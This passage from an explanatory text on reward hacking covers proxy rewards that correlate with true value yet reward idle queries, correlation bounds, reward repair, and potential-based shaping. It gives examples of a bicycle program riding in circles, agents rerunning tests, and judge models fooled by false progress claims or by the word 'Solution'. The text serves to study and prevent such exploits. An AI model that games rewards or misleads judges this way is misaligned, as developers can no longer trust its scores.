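If the two rewards are correlated under the reference policy, the proxy in the last example is not hackable under this definition, because maximising it leads to excellent answers.

A proxy that correlates strongly with true value can still fail when an agent maximises it. Suppose a research agent does thorough work on 50 percent of questions, light work on 49 percent, and sends idle queries on the other 1 percent. The true values are 5, 1 and 0, while the proxy, which counts queries, gives 5, 1 and 10. The correlation is 0.88, yet the policy that maximises the proxy sends idle queries on every question, and the average true value falls from 2.99 to zero.

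The correlation looks more reassuring when the trick is rarer, but the trick is just as harmful. If the agent sends idle queries on only 0.1 percent of questions and replaces its other idle queries with light work, the correlation rises to 0.99, but the same policy still maximises the proxy. A developer who validates a reward on ordinary outputs will see few examples of the behaviour that training will make common.

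A standard inequality shows how far correlation can be trusted as behaviour changes. Let $\mu(x)$ be the share of behaviour $x$ under the reference policy and $\pi(x)$ its share after training, and measure the change by

$$\chi^2 = \sum_x \frac{\pi(x)^2}{\mu(x)} - 1.$$

This is zero if nothing has changed, and it becomes very large if something rare becomes common. We can split the proxy into a part proportional to the true reward and a remainder uncorrelated with it under the reference policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much the remainder can contribute:

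$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\sigma} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\rho}\left(\frac{\tilde J(\pi)-\tilde J(\pi_{\text{ref}})}{\tilde\sigma} - \sqrt{(1-\rho^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation, which must be positive, and $\sigma$ and $\tilde\sigma$ are the standard deviations of the true reward and the proxy under the reference policy.

In the first version of the example, an agent that switches to thorough work on every question has a $\chi^2$ of 1. From the proxy alone, the formula guarantees a true gain of at least 1.0, and the actual gain is 2.01. An agent that switches entirely to idle queries has a $\chi^2$ of 99. Its proxy score rises much more, but the formula allows a true loss of up to 3.1, and the actual loss is 2.99.

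This gives a reason for the common practice of keeping a model close to its earlier behaviour during training. But a limit tight enough to rule out every harmful trick may also rule out a large, genuine improvement. To calculate the guarantee, a developer would need to know the true correlation, which requires reliable judgements of true reward on a good sample of ordinary behaviour. Rare behaviours may be missing from that sample.

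Another approach is to correct the proxy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* proves that its repaired reward is not hackable in the sense of Laidlaw and colleagues. A policy that maximises the repaired reward does at least as well as the reference policy, measured by the true reward. This minimum is useful, but it is low if the reference policy was poor. An agent could meet it while doing no better than the reference policy, or while exploiting the repaired reward, provided its other improvements raised the true reward by more than the exploitation lowered it.

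### Progress rewards that cancel round a loop

Developers often add rewards for progress because a system rewarded only for success may learn very slowly. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained a program to balance a bicycle and then ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The program learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point, because it earned rewards on the half of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost none on the way back.

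Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, found which progress rewards avoid this. The developer gives every state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, which might represent how close it is to completion. Moving from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

$$F(s,s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. If $\gamma$ is 1, later rewards count in full and the extra reward is simply the change in potential. A system that leaves a state and later returns to it has gained nothing on the way round.

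Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) give the example of a bicycle that passes through four positions on the way to a goal worth 100. Each move costs 1. If the developer adds 3 for every move towards the goal, going forward earns 2 and going back loses 1. Each round trip between two positions then earns 1, and the bicycle can repeat it indefinitely, so it earns more by never reaching the goal. Suppose the developer instead gives the four positions potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and adds the change in potential to the reward for each move. Going forward still earns 2, but going back loses 4, so a round trip loses 2, as it did before the developer added anything.

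The proof is short. When we add up the discounted extra rewards over an attempt, each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After $T$ moves, only the ends remain:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1}) = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0).$$

If the final state has a potential of zero, every attempt from the same starting point gains or loses the same amount, $-\Phi(s_0)$. The policies therefore keep their order, and a nearly best policy is still nearly best.

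Ng and colleagues also prove that, conversely, any other kind of added reward might change the best policy unless the developer knows more about the task. Other progress rewards aren't always harmful, but a developer who uses one needs some other reason to think it safe. One example is a bonus for every token of reasoning, which the model earns by writing more and never has to give back.

The same idea applies to the programming agents that learned to run a test repeatedly. Suppose the potential is the number of tests the code passes. Making a failing test pass earns 1, breaking it again loses 1, and running it ten times without changing the code earns nothing. The reward needs no rule against repetition, and an agent that has to repeat an unreliable test is not penalized for it.

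Potential-based reward shaping works even with a judge model that makes mistakes, provided that the potential returns to zero at the end. If an agent persuades the judge that it has made 3 points of progress, it receives 3 points then and loses 3 when the attempt finishes. A developer who lets the agent keep its final progress score removes this protection, because a false claim of progress then earns the same reward as real progress.

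This safety limits how much a potential-based reward can help. An algorithm that compares only the total rewards of whole attempts at the same task would learn nothing from it, because the reward adds the same amount to each total. It can help only if the algorithm gives credit step by step. Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* shows that, for one family of learning algorithms, adding a potential-based reward leads to the same updates throughout training as adding the potentials to the initial estimates of how good each action is, so the developer is in effect giving the system a better initial guess.

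How much this speeds up learning depends on how good the guess is. Klassen's slides describe a grid in which each move has a reward of −1 and goes in the intended direction about 80 percent of the time. A sensible potential is minus the distance to the goal divided by 0.8, so a square 12 steps away has a potential of −15. A developer would find it much harder to estimate how far a half-finished attempt at research or customer service is from success.

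The theorem also implies that flaws in the original reward remain. If a judge model accepts the word "Solution" as a correct answer, writing that word is still the best policy after the developer adds a perfectly designed progress reward. A well-chosen potential may even help the model find that policy sooner.
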